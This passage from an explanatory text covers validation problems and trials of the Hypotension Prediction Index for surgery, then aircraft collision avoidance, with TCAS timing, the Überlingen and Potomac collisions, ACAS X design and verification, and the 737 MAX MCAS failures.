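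In the developers' own tests, the index predicted 88% of hypotensive events fifteen minutes ahead and gave no alarm for 87% of the moments without an event (its specificity), with an AUROC of 0.95. A later version uses the waveform from a finger cuff, for patients who do not need a tube in an artery.

### Two early trials with opposite results

In a small Dutch trial published in JAMA in 2020, Wijnberge and colleagues randomly assigned 68 patients having planned noncardiac surgery to care with or without the index. Anaesthetists aimed for a mean pressure of at least 65 mmHg in both groups, and those using the index also had a treatment guide. The median time in hypotension was 8 minutes with the index and about 33 minutes without it.

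These trials usually report a single number that combines how low the pressure went with how long it stayed there:

average shortfall = (mmHg below 65 × minutes) / length of the operation in minutes

Ten minutes at 60 mmHg in a 200-minute operation gives 5 × 10 / 200, or 0.25 mmHg. In the Dutch trial, the median was 0.10 mmHg with the index and 0.44 mmHg without it.

The same year, Maheshwari and colleagues reported a trial in Anesthesiology with 214 patients having moderate- or high-risk noncardiac surgery. The alarm again sounded at 85, and a flowchart suggested fluid, drugs or observation. The median shortfall was 0.14 mmHg in both groups. Anaesthetists gave no treatment after about half of the alarms. Maheshwari's team thought the warning might have been too short, the flowchart might have been too complicated, or anaesthetists might have ignored the alarm.

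According to a trial registration on Onderzoek met mensen, a Dutch register of medical research, poor compliance is the most likely reason for this result, and the index was associated with less hypotension in the episodes where clinicians did intervene. But clinicians chose when to intervene, so this comparison has the same weakness as the TREWS study's comparison of prompt and late responses to sepsis alerts. Maheshwari's patients also had less hypotension to prevent. The control group's median shortfall was 0.14 mmHg, close to the 0.10 mmHg that the Dutch patients reached with the index.

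Poor compliance also ended Edwards Lifesciences' *Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) SMART-BP Trial*, which listed 11 US hospitals and was meant to compare complications within 30 days of surgery. The company stopped it in December 2022, after 406 patients had enrolled, because staff had not followed the study protocol. A device that doctors often don't follow even in its maker's own trial may have little effect in ordinary use, however accurate it is.

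On average across the trials, patients had less hypotension when the index was used. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which it reduced the average shortfall by 0.21 mmHg and the time in hypotension by about ten minutes. Enevoldsen and Vistisen reply that this does not show that the index predicts well. Its alarm may only have made anaesthetists pay more attention to blood pressure, and an ordinary alarm at 75 mmHg might have done the same.

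### How missing readings made prediction look easy

Enevoldsen and Vistisen became suspicious because the published results looked too good. At one alarm threshold, the index detected more than 60% of events five minutes ahead with almost no false alarms (a specificity of about 100%). *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics*, an editorial from the same year, calls prediction this accurate "not impossible, but arguably unlikely", because blood loss and the surgeon's own movements can lower the pressure without warning.

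They found a likely explanation in how Hatib and colleagues chose their data. For an event, Hatib's team took the reading 5, 10 or 15 minutes before hypotension began, whatever the pressure was. For a non-event, they took the middle of a 30-minute stretch in which the pressure stayed above 75 mmHg. A patient who stayed at 70 mmHg for an hour and never became hypotensive therefore counted as neither an event nor a non-event.

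Ten made-up readings show the effect. Each row gives a patient's pressure and whether hypotension followed five minutes later:

| Pressure now (mmHg) | Hypotension follows | In the selected data |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | Yes | Yes |
| 68 | No | No |
| 70 | Yes | Yes |
| 71 | No | No |
| 73 | Yes | Yes |
| 74 | No | No |
| 79 | No | Yes |
| 82 | Yes | Yes |
| 85 | No | Yes |
| 92 | No | Yes |

An alarm that sounds whenever the pressure is below 75 goes off six times in these patients and is correct three times. Its specificity is 50%, because it wrongly flags three of the six patients who stay well. In the selected data, the same alarm goes off three times and is correct every time, so its specificity and positive predictive value both rise to 100%.

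The AUROC rises too. Pairing each of the four events with each of the six non-events gives 24 pairs. The event has the lower pressure in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.71. After the selection, only 12 pairs remain, and the event has the lower pressure in 11, so the AUROC is 0.92. The alarm still misses the patient at 82 mmHg, but the selection removed all its false alarms. This is selection bias, because the researchers' choice of data makes the prediction easier than it would be in an operating room. It is a separate fault from the label leakage in Epic's sepsis model.

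The selection may also have made the model worse. If every training example below 75 mmHg ended in hypotension, the model could learn to predict hypotension from the current pressure alone, because the other 22 features could not improve its predictions in that range. Two patients at 70 mmHg, one with a reassuring waveform and one with a worrying waveform, would then both get high scores, although the waveform is meant to tell such patients apart. Enevoldsen and Vistisen present this as speculation because they could not inspect the model.

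Most later validation studies did not settle the matter. Of the eight that Enevoldsen and Vistisen found, three selected readings in the same way, and three more showed similarly lopsided results without explaining exactly how they chose non-events. A study by Ranucci and colleagues avoided the bias by taking readings five to seven minutes before both events and non-events. The index's AUROC was 0.77, but the study included only 77 events.

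### The index against a simple pressure alarm

An anaesthetist can already see the mean pressure, so the value of the index depends on how much better it predicts low pressure than the mean pressure does. Hatib and colleagues instead compared the index with the recent change in pressure. That change is a weak predictor, since a patient whose pressure has dropped from 110 to 100 mmHg is usually safer than one whose pressure has stayed at 67 mmHg.

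Another simple method draws a straight line through the current reading and the one from a minute earlier. If the pressure was 76 mmHg a minute ago and is 74 now, the line reaches 64 in five minutes. Enevoldsen and Vistisen describe a study in which this method had an AUROC of 0.93 for hypotension two minutes ahead when the researchers selected readings as Hatib's team had, so a result above 0.9 on data selected this way does not require machine learning. In an analysis without that selection, the method predicted hypotension no better than the current pressure did.

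The developers' best evidence came from a 2020 study by Davies and colleagues, in which the index had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.81 for mean pressure. Edwards Lifesciences' brochure *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index software* also claims that the index predicts better than mean pressure and several other measures. But in the Davies study, only the index's results were lopsided in the way that selection bias would produce, and the reason is not clear from the published methods. Vistisen was himself a co-author of that study.

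*The hypotension prediction index is equally effective* directly compares the index with mean arterial pressure in 100 patients having moderate- to high-risk noncardiac surgery. An alarm at a mean pressure of 73 mmHg agreed with the index's standard alarm 97% of the time. For predicting hypotension within five minutes, the AUROC was 0.89 for the index and 0.88 for mean pressure alone. These results fit the suspicion that the index had learned mostly from the current pressure. A hospital could set a 73 mmHg alarm on an ordinary monitor without buying new software.

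Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, compared the index with pressure thresholds on measures that matter more in an operating room: how long before hypotension the alarm came, how often it was right and how many events it missed. According to Monard, Ferlay and colleagues (2026), in *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy*, that study found that the index had a positive predictive value of 55.6% and gave 2.6 minutes of warning. An earlier study of the finger-cuff version, which also followed patients forward from each alarm, found a positive predictive value of 80%. Monard and colleagues also caution that using repeated readings can inflate accuracy.

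A warning of 2.6 minutes is much shorter than the 15 minutes in the developers' headline result. If an injection of ephedrine takes a minute to work, the anaesthetist has about a minute and a half to find the cause, choose the drug and give it. Fluid takes several minutes to run in, so the pressure would often fall before the fluid could help. With so little time, an anaesthetist may skip the diagnosis and give the quickest drug, even if the patient is short of blood.

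The developers have made two main replies. The first, in the 2018 paper, was that false alarms in patients whose pressure falls to between 65 and 75 mmHg are not an important problem and might even be useful. This is reasonable for some of the alarms, since a patient heading for 66 mmHg may well need attention. But a reading that stays at 74 needs no treatment, and leaving such readings out hides how often the alarm sounds unnecessarily.

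In *Clinically framed analysis of the hypotension prediction index*, Davies, Jian and colleagues (2024) also reanalysed data from nine earlier studies, using two methods. Four of the team's ten members worked for Edwards. They acknowledge that the original validation left out a "grey zone", and that researchers should test such algorithms on data as they occur in practice. To answer the critics fully, a reanalysis must also show that the index predicts hypotension better than the current mean pressure does on the same readings. In *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*, Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024) still held that the selection bias might have forced the algorithm to learn almost exclusively from mean pressure.

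### Do patients recover better?

Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues tested whether using the index reduced kidney injury after surgery, an outcome that matters to patients. They randomly assigned 958 people having major abdominal surgery, at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan, to care using the index or usual care, and analysed the 917 with complete kidney data. Every hospital already had experience with the index, and Edwards neither supplied equipment nor took part in the analysis. Within a week, 6.1% of the index group and 7.0% of the usual-care group had moderate or severe kidney injury. Complications of any kind affected 31.9% of the index group and 29.7% of the usual-care group, and the median hospital stay was six days in both.

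The trial does not rule out a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in kidney injury from 10% to 5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 46% lower risk with the index to a 49% higher risk. If the true rates were 7.0% and 6.1%, a trial would need about 12,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the rule of thumb used earlier for SMART.

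It is also hard to say why the index did not help, because the researchers did not record blood pressure during the operations or how closely anaesthetists followed the plan. The index may have failed to reduce hypotension, or reduced it without protecting the kidneys. Anaesthetists gave drugs that raise blood pressure or strengthen the heart to 89% of patients in the index group, compared with 77% in the other group, so the alarms probably changed what they did.

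*Year in Review 2025* describes a smaller trial that did measure blood pressure, in which Habicher and colleagues randomised 150 patients having lung surgery. The index group had fewer and shorter episodes of hypotension. Kidney injury occurred in five of 75 patients with the index and three of 71 without it, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance. Laboratory markers of kidney stress did not differ between the groups.

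Larger trials have used higher pressure targets, instead of the index, to test whether preventing hypotension helps at all. In *Proactive vs Reactive Treatment of Hypotension During Surgery* (2025), known as PRETREAT, anaesthetists at two Dutch hospitals aimed for at least 70, 80 or 90 mmHg depending on each patient's risk of hypotension. According to Critical Care Reviews, this cut the total shortfall below 65 mmHg by about 60%, from an average of 70.6 to 28.5 mmHg-minutes per patient. But six months later, patients in the two groups reported almost the same disability, 17.7 and 18.2 on a scale from 0 to 100. The organisers stopped the trial early because it had almost no chance of showing a worthwhile benefit.

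*A sub-study of the POISE-3 randomized trial* (2025) found no benefit for the kidneys from a target above 80 mmHg combined with stopping patients' blood pressure medicines around the time of surgery. The results of these four trials were:

| Trial | Patients analysed | Strategy tested | Kidney injury with the strategy | Kidney injury in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal surgery, Spain and Jordan | 917 | Index alarm at 80 | 6.1% | 7.0% |
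| Lung surgery | 146 | Index alarm at 70 | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| PRETREAT | 3,247 | Targets of 70, 80 or 90 mmHg | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| POISE-3 sub-study | 7,307 | Target above 80 mmHg and medicines stopped | 15.1% | 14.4% |

The percentages are comparable only within a row, because the trials defined kidney injury differently and treated different patients. The comparison group in POISE-3 followed a strategy for avoiding high blood pressure, while those in the other three trials received usual care.

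PRETREAT's patients were fairly healthy, with a median age of 59, and 29% of those analysed did not report their disability at six months. Sicker patients might have more to gain, but personal targets also failed to improve outcomes in IMPROVE-multi, a German trial that enrolled 1,142 high-risk patients having major abdominal surgery (American College of Cardiology, *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management*, 2025). That trial based each patient's target on their own blood pressure at night. INPRESS, a much smaller trial, remains the main evidence that a personal target helps.

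These results matter for the index even though most of the trials did not use it. If cutting the shortfall by 60% does not improve recovery in ordinary surgical patients, then perfectly predicting hypotension probably won't either, unless the warning leads to a better treatment. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues suggest that treatment may need to be tailored more closely to each patient. That is plausible, since restoring lost blood and narrowing the vessels can produce the same pressure reading but affect blood flow differently.

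Treating false alarms can also push the pressure too high. *Hypotension Prediction Index Software Compared with Standard Advanced Haemodynamic Monitoring*, a retrospective study of major aortic surgery, found that patients managed with the index had more episodes of pressure above 90 and 100 mmHg. A randomised trial by Tsoumpa and colleagues also found that patients managed with the index spent more time with high pressure. Trials that measure only the minutes spent below 65 mmHg would not detect this harm.

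The clearest benefit that patients could feel was in caesarean sections, where the mother is usually awake and a drop in pressure can quickly make her sick. *The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension* reports a randomised trial that analysed 96 women. The average shortfall in pressure was 0.24 mmHg with the index and 1.67 mmHg without it, and fewer women in the index group had nausea and vomiting. The index ran on a finger cuff that measures pressure at every heartbeat, while the control group had ordinary non-invasive monitoring, which typically takes a reading every few minutes. The benefit may therefore have come from continuous measurement rather than prediction.

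A trial with three groups could separate these effects. All patients would have continuous monitoring, with the index in one group, a plain alarm at 73 mmHg in another and no extra alarm in the third. If the first two groups did equally well and better than the third, the benefit would be due to the early alarm rather than the machine learning. The next result may not answer this, because Edwards Lifesciences' *HPI (Hypotension Prediction Index) Care Trial*, planned for 350 heart surgery patients, compares the index with usual care and aims to reduce the average duration of hypotension.

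## Collision avoidance between aircraft

An anaesthetist may have two or three minutes to judge a blood pressure warning, but an airline pilot should respond to a collision warning within five seconds. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an onboard computer that tracks nearby aircraft and, if one comes too close, tells the pilots to climb or descend. It is a last resort if air traffic controllers and planning tools such as SMART have failed to keep two aircraft apart. After a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986, the US required TCAS on large airliners from 1993.

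TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, a computer works out the best action for each situation in advance and stores the results in a table. Researchers have compressed an early table for drones into neural networks and tried to prove that the networks are safe.

### How TCAS times its warnings

About once a second, TCAS sends a radio signal, and each nearby aircraft replies through its transponder, the device that also answers air traffic control radar. TCAS calculates the distance from the delay before the reply, and the reply usually contains the altitude. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off.

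TCAS judges the danger mainly by the time left until the two aircraft are closest, as a booklet by the FAA explains:

seconds to closest approach = 3,600 × distance in nautical miles / closing speed in knots

Two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each close at 900 knots. When they are 12 nautical miles apart, they have 48 seconds left, and each crew gets a traffic advisory. A voice says "Traffic, traffic" and a display shows the other aircraft, so that the pilots can look for it. At 8.75 nautical miles, with 35 seconds left, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction such as "Climb, climb". It makes a similar calculation for altitude and warns only if both tests show a danger. The warning times are shorter at low altitude, where aircraft routinely fly closer together:

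| Own altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1,000 feet above ground | 20 seconds | None |
| 1,000 to 2,350 feet above ground | 25 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 2,350 to 5,000 feet | 30 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 5,000 to 10,000 feet | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 10,000 to 20,000 feet | 45 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Above 20,000 feet | 48 seconds | 35 seconds |

Alerts based only on the time to closest approach would miss some dangers. An aircraft half a nautical mile away and closing at 20 knots is 90 seconds from closest approach, but a single turn could bring it much closer. TCAS therefore also applies a minimum distance, which is 1.1 nautical miles for a resolution advisory at cruising altitude.

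To choose a direction, TCAS projects a climb and a descent and compares the vertical gap each would leave. It avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough vertical separation (300 to 700 feet, depending on altitude) without doing so. If both aircraft have TCAS, the first to choose a direction signals the other to go the opposite way. If they choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

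The calculation assumes that the pilot begins the manoeuvre within five seconds and reaches a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute. If TCAS later strengthens or reverses the instruction, it assumes a response within 2.5 seconds. At cruising height, a pilot who starts climbing after five seconds gains about 710 feet in the 35 seconds available, more than the 600 feet TCAS aims for there. A pilot who takes ten seconds gains about 590. With only 15 seconds' warning near the ground, the same two pilots gain about 210 and 85 feet, and the rest of the separation has to come from the existing gap or the other aircraft's manoeuvre. Pilots therefore have no time to check the instruction before acting on it. Airbus offers an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre, which removes the pilot's reaction delay.

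FAA safety studies estimated that TCAS would reduce near-collisions by more than 90%. They also found that it would cause a few that would not otherwise have happened. TCAS relies on the altitude that the other aircraft reports, and on the other pilot not manoeuvring in a way that defeats its instruction.

### Two conflicting instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet from Moscow and a Boeing 757 cargo jet, both equipped with TCAS, were cruising at 36,000 feet on crossing courses over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was working two screens alone, with some of his equipment out of service for maintenance, and noticed the conflict late.

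| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent" to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
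| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out the TCAS command to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, according to the German BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

The Tupolev's crew had reason to trust the controller. His instruction came first, they were already descending, and he could see the whole traffic picture. But he did not know what instructions TCAS had given either crew. When a controller lacks that information, it is dangerous for one crew to follow TCAS and the other to follow the controller, because both aircraft may well climb or both descend. Had both crews followed TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended. They could also have been safe if both had followed compatible instructions from the controller in time.

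The rules at the time were ambiguous about which instruction took precedence. The European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol says in FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* that a resolution advisory overrides everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. Slides by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) describe the same rule in FAA guidance, which requires pilots to respond to a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that, under the same guidance, a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

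Engineers also changed the software after a pilot manoeuvred against the displayed instruction at Überlingen, as one had in a near-collision in Japan the year before. TCAS could already reverse an instruction, but it worked badly when two aircraft at nearly the same height were both climbing or both descending. The FAA booklet says that version 7.1 recognises this situation and can reverse one aircraft's instruction. Version 7.1 also replaced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", because some pilots had responded to the old wording by climbing or descending faster.

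### How ACAS X weighs a collision against a needless alert

TCAS often issues resolution advisories when nothing is wrong. An aircraft climbing quickly may be about to level off 1,000 feet below another, as its controller intended, but TCAS may detect only the fast climb. Engineers have added special rules to reduce these alerts, and each new rule can interact with the old ones.

ACAS X, which researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed for the FAA, works differently. The designers describe how aircraft move and how bad each outcome is, and a computer calculates when to alert. The description takes the form of a Markov decision process, which has four parts:

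- the possible situations, or states, such as the height difference, both climb rates and the time left
- the possible actions, such as no alert, "climb" or "descend"
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action
- the cost of each outcome, high for a near-collision and low for an alert

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the aircraft got there. With Q(s, a) for the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards,

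Q(s, a) = cost of a in s + Σ (probability of next state s′) × (lowest Q in s′)

The computer solves the problem backwards, starting from the closest approach. Nothing remains to decide at that point, so the penalty depends only on whether the aircraft are too close, usually within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For one second earlier, the computer finds the action with the lowest average penalty across what might happen in that second. It repeats the calculation for two seconds earlier, and so on, and stores the penalties in a table. In flight, the software only has to look up the answer.

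The aircraft's sensors never give the exact state. ACAS X therefore keeps several possible states, each with a probability, and averages the stored costs over them. Suppose a near-collision costs 1,000 points and an alert costs 5. The tracker gives a 70% chance that the other aircraft will pass below and a 30% chance that it will pass above. With made-up chances of a near-collision, the choice looks like this:

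| Action | Near-collision if it passes below | Near-collision if it passes above | Average chance | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 2% | 2% | 2% | 20 |
| Climb | 0.1% | 4% | 1.27% | 12.7 + 5 = 17.7 |
| Descend | 4% | 0.1% | 2.83% | 28.3 + 5 = 33.3 |

"Climb" has the lowest penalty. If the tracker gave each possibility a 50% probability, climbing would have a penalty of 25.5 and the system would stay silent. If it gave a 95% probability that the other aircraft would pass below, the penalty for climbing would be about 8. In the real table, the penalty for staying silent also accounts for the system's option to alert a second later, when it may have better data.

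The table's recommendations depend as much on the chosen penalties as on the data. If the penalty for an alert were 10 points in the example, the table would recommend no alert, although the danger would be the same. No experiment can show that the penalty for a needless alert should be exactly 5 points, so designers adjust the penalties until simulated encounters give an acceptable balance between safety and needless alerts. The recommendations also depend on how designers assume pilots will behave. If pilots respond more slowly than assumed, some alerts will come too late.

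NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) cites FAA simulations of recorded encounters, in which ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, improved safety by 20% over TCAS and cut alerts by 65%. The core of the system is closer to planning, although NTSB describes the algorithms as based on machine learning. The computer calculates the table from a model of how aircraft move, but engineers can estimate parts of that model from radar data.

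The technical standard for ACAS Xa was ready in 2018, but by January 2026 nobody had put the system into operation. Europe did not accept the standard until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus did not want to fit equipment they could not certify for European airspace. In the US, the FAA stopped certifying new TCAS designs in 2022, but manufacturers can go on making the existing ones indefinitely, and no rule requires airlines to switch to ACAS Xa.

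### What a proof about a neural network covers

ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can also recommend turns. These turns make the table much larger, and an early prototype needed more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified flight computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce that table in less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five actions: no alert, or a gentle or sharp turn to the left or right. The drone takes the action with the lowest score.

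The networks only approximate the table, so they might give a dangerous answer between the points their developers tested. Testing 100 values for each of the five inputs would take ten billion runs and still miss the values in between. Formal verification instead uses mathematics to cover every input in a range.

It is possible because these networks are built from simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum x and outputs max(0, x), so it is either off or passes x on unchanged. Take a toy network with one unit, whose score is

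y = 3 − max(0, x − 1)

We can prove that y is at least 2 for all of the infinitely many values of x from 0 to 2 by splitting the range into two cases. If x is 1 or less, the unit is off and y = 3. If x is more than 1, y = 4 − x, which is at least 2 because x is at most 2.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, so there are up to 2^300 combinations of on and off, too many to check one by one. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a solver, *Reluplex*, that avoids checking most of them. It first looks for a dangerous input without requiring every unit to follow the rule, then corrects the units that break it. It splits a unit into two cases, on and off, only when corrections keep failing. If every case ends in a contradiction, no dangerous input exists.

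The researchers checked ten properties. One was that "no alert" should never get the best score when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. The solver proved this for the 42 networks on which they tested it. For some other properties, it found counterexamples, which are exact inputs that break the rule, or ran out of time. Engineers can examine a counterexample and correct the network.

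These proofs cover one decision at a time, but avoiding a collision takes a sequence of decisions. A network could give a sensible answer every second and still alternate between left and right until the drone collided. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) therefore combined bounds on a network's outputs with a calculation of everywhere the aircraft could go next. They proved that some networks modelled on ACAS X avoid collisions as long as both aircraft stay within set limits on how they move, but they found possible collisions when they relaxed those limits.

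Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, found encounters that ended in a collision when a drone followed the compressed networks, even though they assumed that the sensors were perfect, the drone obeyed instantly and the other aircraft flew straight. This does not contradict the proofs by Katz and colleagues, because none of the ten properties was a guarantee that the drone would never collide. Nor does it show that ACAS Xu itself is unsafe, because its published standard still uses tables rather than these networks.

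Even a proof about a whole encounter holds only if the other aircraft moves as the mathematical model assumes and the sensors stay within their stated errors. Jia and Rinard (2021) also showed that a network can misbehave on an input that had been verified as safe, because the verification assumed exact arithmetic, while the computer rounds numbers. Damour and colleagues (2021) proposed a compromise for certification, in which the aircraft uses the network only where a proof shows that it agrees closely enough with the table, and carries the relevant part of the table for the remaining cases.

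### False alerts near Washington and fake satellite positions

In the first week of March 2025, TCAS gave ten false resolution advisories to airliners and US Coast Guard aircraft near Reagan National Airport, and three aircraft broke off their landings. Two senior Democrats in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) relayed this account in a letter, citing an FAA briefing. The FAA traced the alerts to the Secret Service's anti-drone equipment. According to the letter, the FAA had approved the equipment for certain radio frequencies, with filters to protect neighbouring ones, but the Secret Service allegedly ran it outside those limits and without the required notice.

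The pilots could not have known that the alerts were false. The rule adopted after Überlingen required them to follow the alerts, so interference on the ground caused real manoeuvres in crowded airspace. Breaking off a landing is routine, and doing so ten times unnecessarily is far better than one collision. The longer-term danger is alert fatigue, because pilots may start to distrust advisories and the next one may be real. The FAA was better placed than the pilots to solve the problem, by finding the transmitter.

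Most aircraft now broadcast their position about once a second through a system called ADS-B. The position usually comes from GPS, which can be jammed or spoofed. Jamming drowns out the weak satellite signals, so the receiver can't determine its position. Spoofing sends the receiver false signals and is worse because the receiver may report a wrong position with no sign of an error. Since 2023, airline crews near several war zones have experienced spoofing, and some have received false warnings that they were about to hit the ground.

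TCAS is largely protected from wrong broadcast positions because it measures distance from the delay of a transponder's reply. Some versions use broadcast positions to track distant aircraft, but they check those positions with a radio query once a minute, and every ten seconds as the other aircraft gets closer. TCAS switches to its own measurements before it issues any warning. ACAS X makes more use of the broadcasts, but the NTSB says it checks them against transponder replies and can still warn pilots if the broadcasts are wrong. Simpler traffic displays for small aircraft rely on the broadcasts alone, with no such check.

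Such a check works only if the two sources fail for different reasons. False GPS signals don't change the delay of a transponder's reply, but the counter-drone equipment in Washington seems to have disturbed the radio channel that TCAS depends on. A collision avoidance system that used only GPS broadcasts might not have been affected by that interference, but it would have been exposed to spoofing.

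### The warning before the Potomac collision

On 29 January 2025, five weeks before the false alerts, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and PSA Airlines Flight 5342 collided over the Potomac River half a mile from Reagan National, killing all 67 people aboard. About 20 seconds before the collision, the airliner's crew received a spoken TCAS traffic advisory, "Traffic, traffic". Pilots may not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and TCAS did not instruct the crew to climb because it blocks all resolution advisories below 900 feet during a descent. The crew were busy with the landing, and the spoken alert did not include the helicopter's position.

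The block dates from a time when aircraft waiting on the runway could set off resolution advisories in aircraft about to land. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so TCAS could now ignore most of that traffic, but nobody had lowered the limits. The NTSB concluded that TCAS had worked as designed but that the design was inadequate for this encounter.

Investigators then simulated how other equipment would have performed. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, summarises some of the results, and the final report gives the rest:

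| Simulated equipment | Result |
|---|---|
| Airliner with a display using ADS-B broadcasts | Warnings 59 and 35 seconds before the collision, giving the helicopter's direction and distance |
| Airliner with ACAS Xa as now designed | Traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier than with TCAS, still no instruction |
| Airliner with ACAS Xa giving instructions down to 300 feet | Risk of a near-collision more than 90% lower |
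| Helicopter with ACAS Xr, a version still in development | Risk of a near-collision more than 50% lower |

A better algorithm alone would have given the crew eight more seconds. Most of the benefit came from letting the algorithm give instructions at a lower height. The 90% figure assumes that the pilots would have followed the instructions, which is reasonable because PSA had trained them to. But the figure covers one type of encounter, chosen after the accident, and doesn't show how many needless alerts a lower limit would cause.

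That number could be large at this airport. Between January 2018 and February 2025, the NTSB counted 4,067 occasions on which an aeroplane and a helicopter on two nearby routes came within 1,000 feet of each other, and 348 within 500 feet. Many of those pilots were probably keeping clear of the other aircraft by eye. If a lower limit had triggered alerts in even a tenth of these encounters, crews would have had to manoeuvre close to the ground more than 400 times.

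The controller also had a warning system, but it often gave false alarms. The tower's conflict alert looks and sounds the same whether two aircraft are about to collide or are already moving apart. In the half hour before the accident, it could be heard in the background of 18 of the controllers' transmissions. The NTSB cited research estimates that 81% to 87% of such alerts are nuisance alerts, a positive predictive value of 13% to 19%. On the night of the accident, the controller responded about six seconds after the alert began, partly because he was finishing a conversation with another helicopter.

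Even an accurate warning can go unnoticed. The helicopter's crew had tablets that could have shown the airliner 48 seconds before the collision. But the crew probably wore them strapped to their thighs, below their normal line of sight, while flying low at night with night-vision goggles. The tablets' audio was not connected to the crew's helmets, so they could not have heard an alert over the engine noise.

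In a letter to the FAA, the NTSB (2026) recommended requiring ACAS X on new and existing airliners. It also asked the agency to study lower limits for alerts before requiring them, which is sensible given the number of close encounters. Another recommendation would require most aircraft in controlled airspace to receive ADS-B broadcasts as well as send them. FedScoop's *FAA brings on AI, software partner for ATC modernization* puts the cost at about $50,000 per aircraft. American Airlines has already fitted receivers to more than 300 Airbus jets. Before the accident, the FAA said the existing requirements were adequate, but one of its officials later told investigators that the agency supported a wider requirement.

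### The 737 MAX and the cost of obeying a wrong command

Pilots should obey TCAS without checking it, but in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX the pilots needed to overrule a program called MCAS and could not do so in time. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a vane on the fuselage indicated that the nose was too high. It was a short set of fixed rules, not AI, and it used only one of the aircraft's two vanes at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the vane in use gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The crashes killed 346 people.

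The pilots could stop each push with a switch on the control wheel, but MCAS could start again five seconds later. They could disable it by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail. Boeing's safety case relied on them to recognise the problem quickly and cut the power, but the company had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. A US House committee reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. In the accidents, the faulty vane also set off other warnings, which made the cause harder to find.

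The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit, the crew cut the power to the motor, and they reached their destination. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Whether a pilot should override a command depends on how likely it is to be wrong, and on what each mistake would cost. Let q be the chance that the command is wrong, h the harm from obeying a wrong command, and c the harm from refusing a right one. Refusing is better only when

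q·h > (1 − q)·c, so q > c / (c + h)

For TCAS at cruising height, refusing a correct instruction may cause a collision, while obeying a false one usually means a few hundred feet of unnecessary climb. If the first error is 1,000 times as bad as the second, the pilot should refuse only when more than 99.9% sure that the instruction is wrong. A pilot cannot become that sure in five seconds unless the instruction would obviously fly the aircraft into the ground. With MCAS, refusing a correct nose-down push would seldom have mattered much, but obeying a series of false ones was fatal. With the ratio reversed, a 0.1% chance that a push was false was enough to justify overriding it.

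The same calculation is why TCAS is restricted near the ground. A false instruction to descend does little harm at 30,000 feet but could kill everyone aboard at 500 feet, so TCAS blocks that instruction below 1,100 feet. A false instruction to climb during a landing is much less dangerous, so if the FAA lowers the limits for ACAS Xa, it could allow instructions to climb at heights where it still blocks instructions to descend.

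Boeing changed MCAS before the 737 MAX returned to service in the US at the end of 2020. The program now compares both vanes and does nothing if they disagree. It pushes the nose down only once each time the vanes show that it is too high, and never so hard that the pilots can't hold it up with the control column. Pilots can now recover even if they take ten seconds to understand what is happening.

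## Polyp detection during colonoscopy

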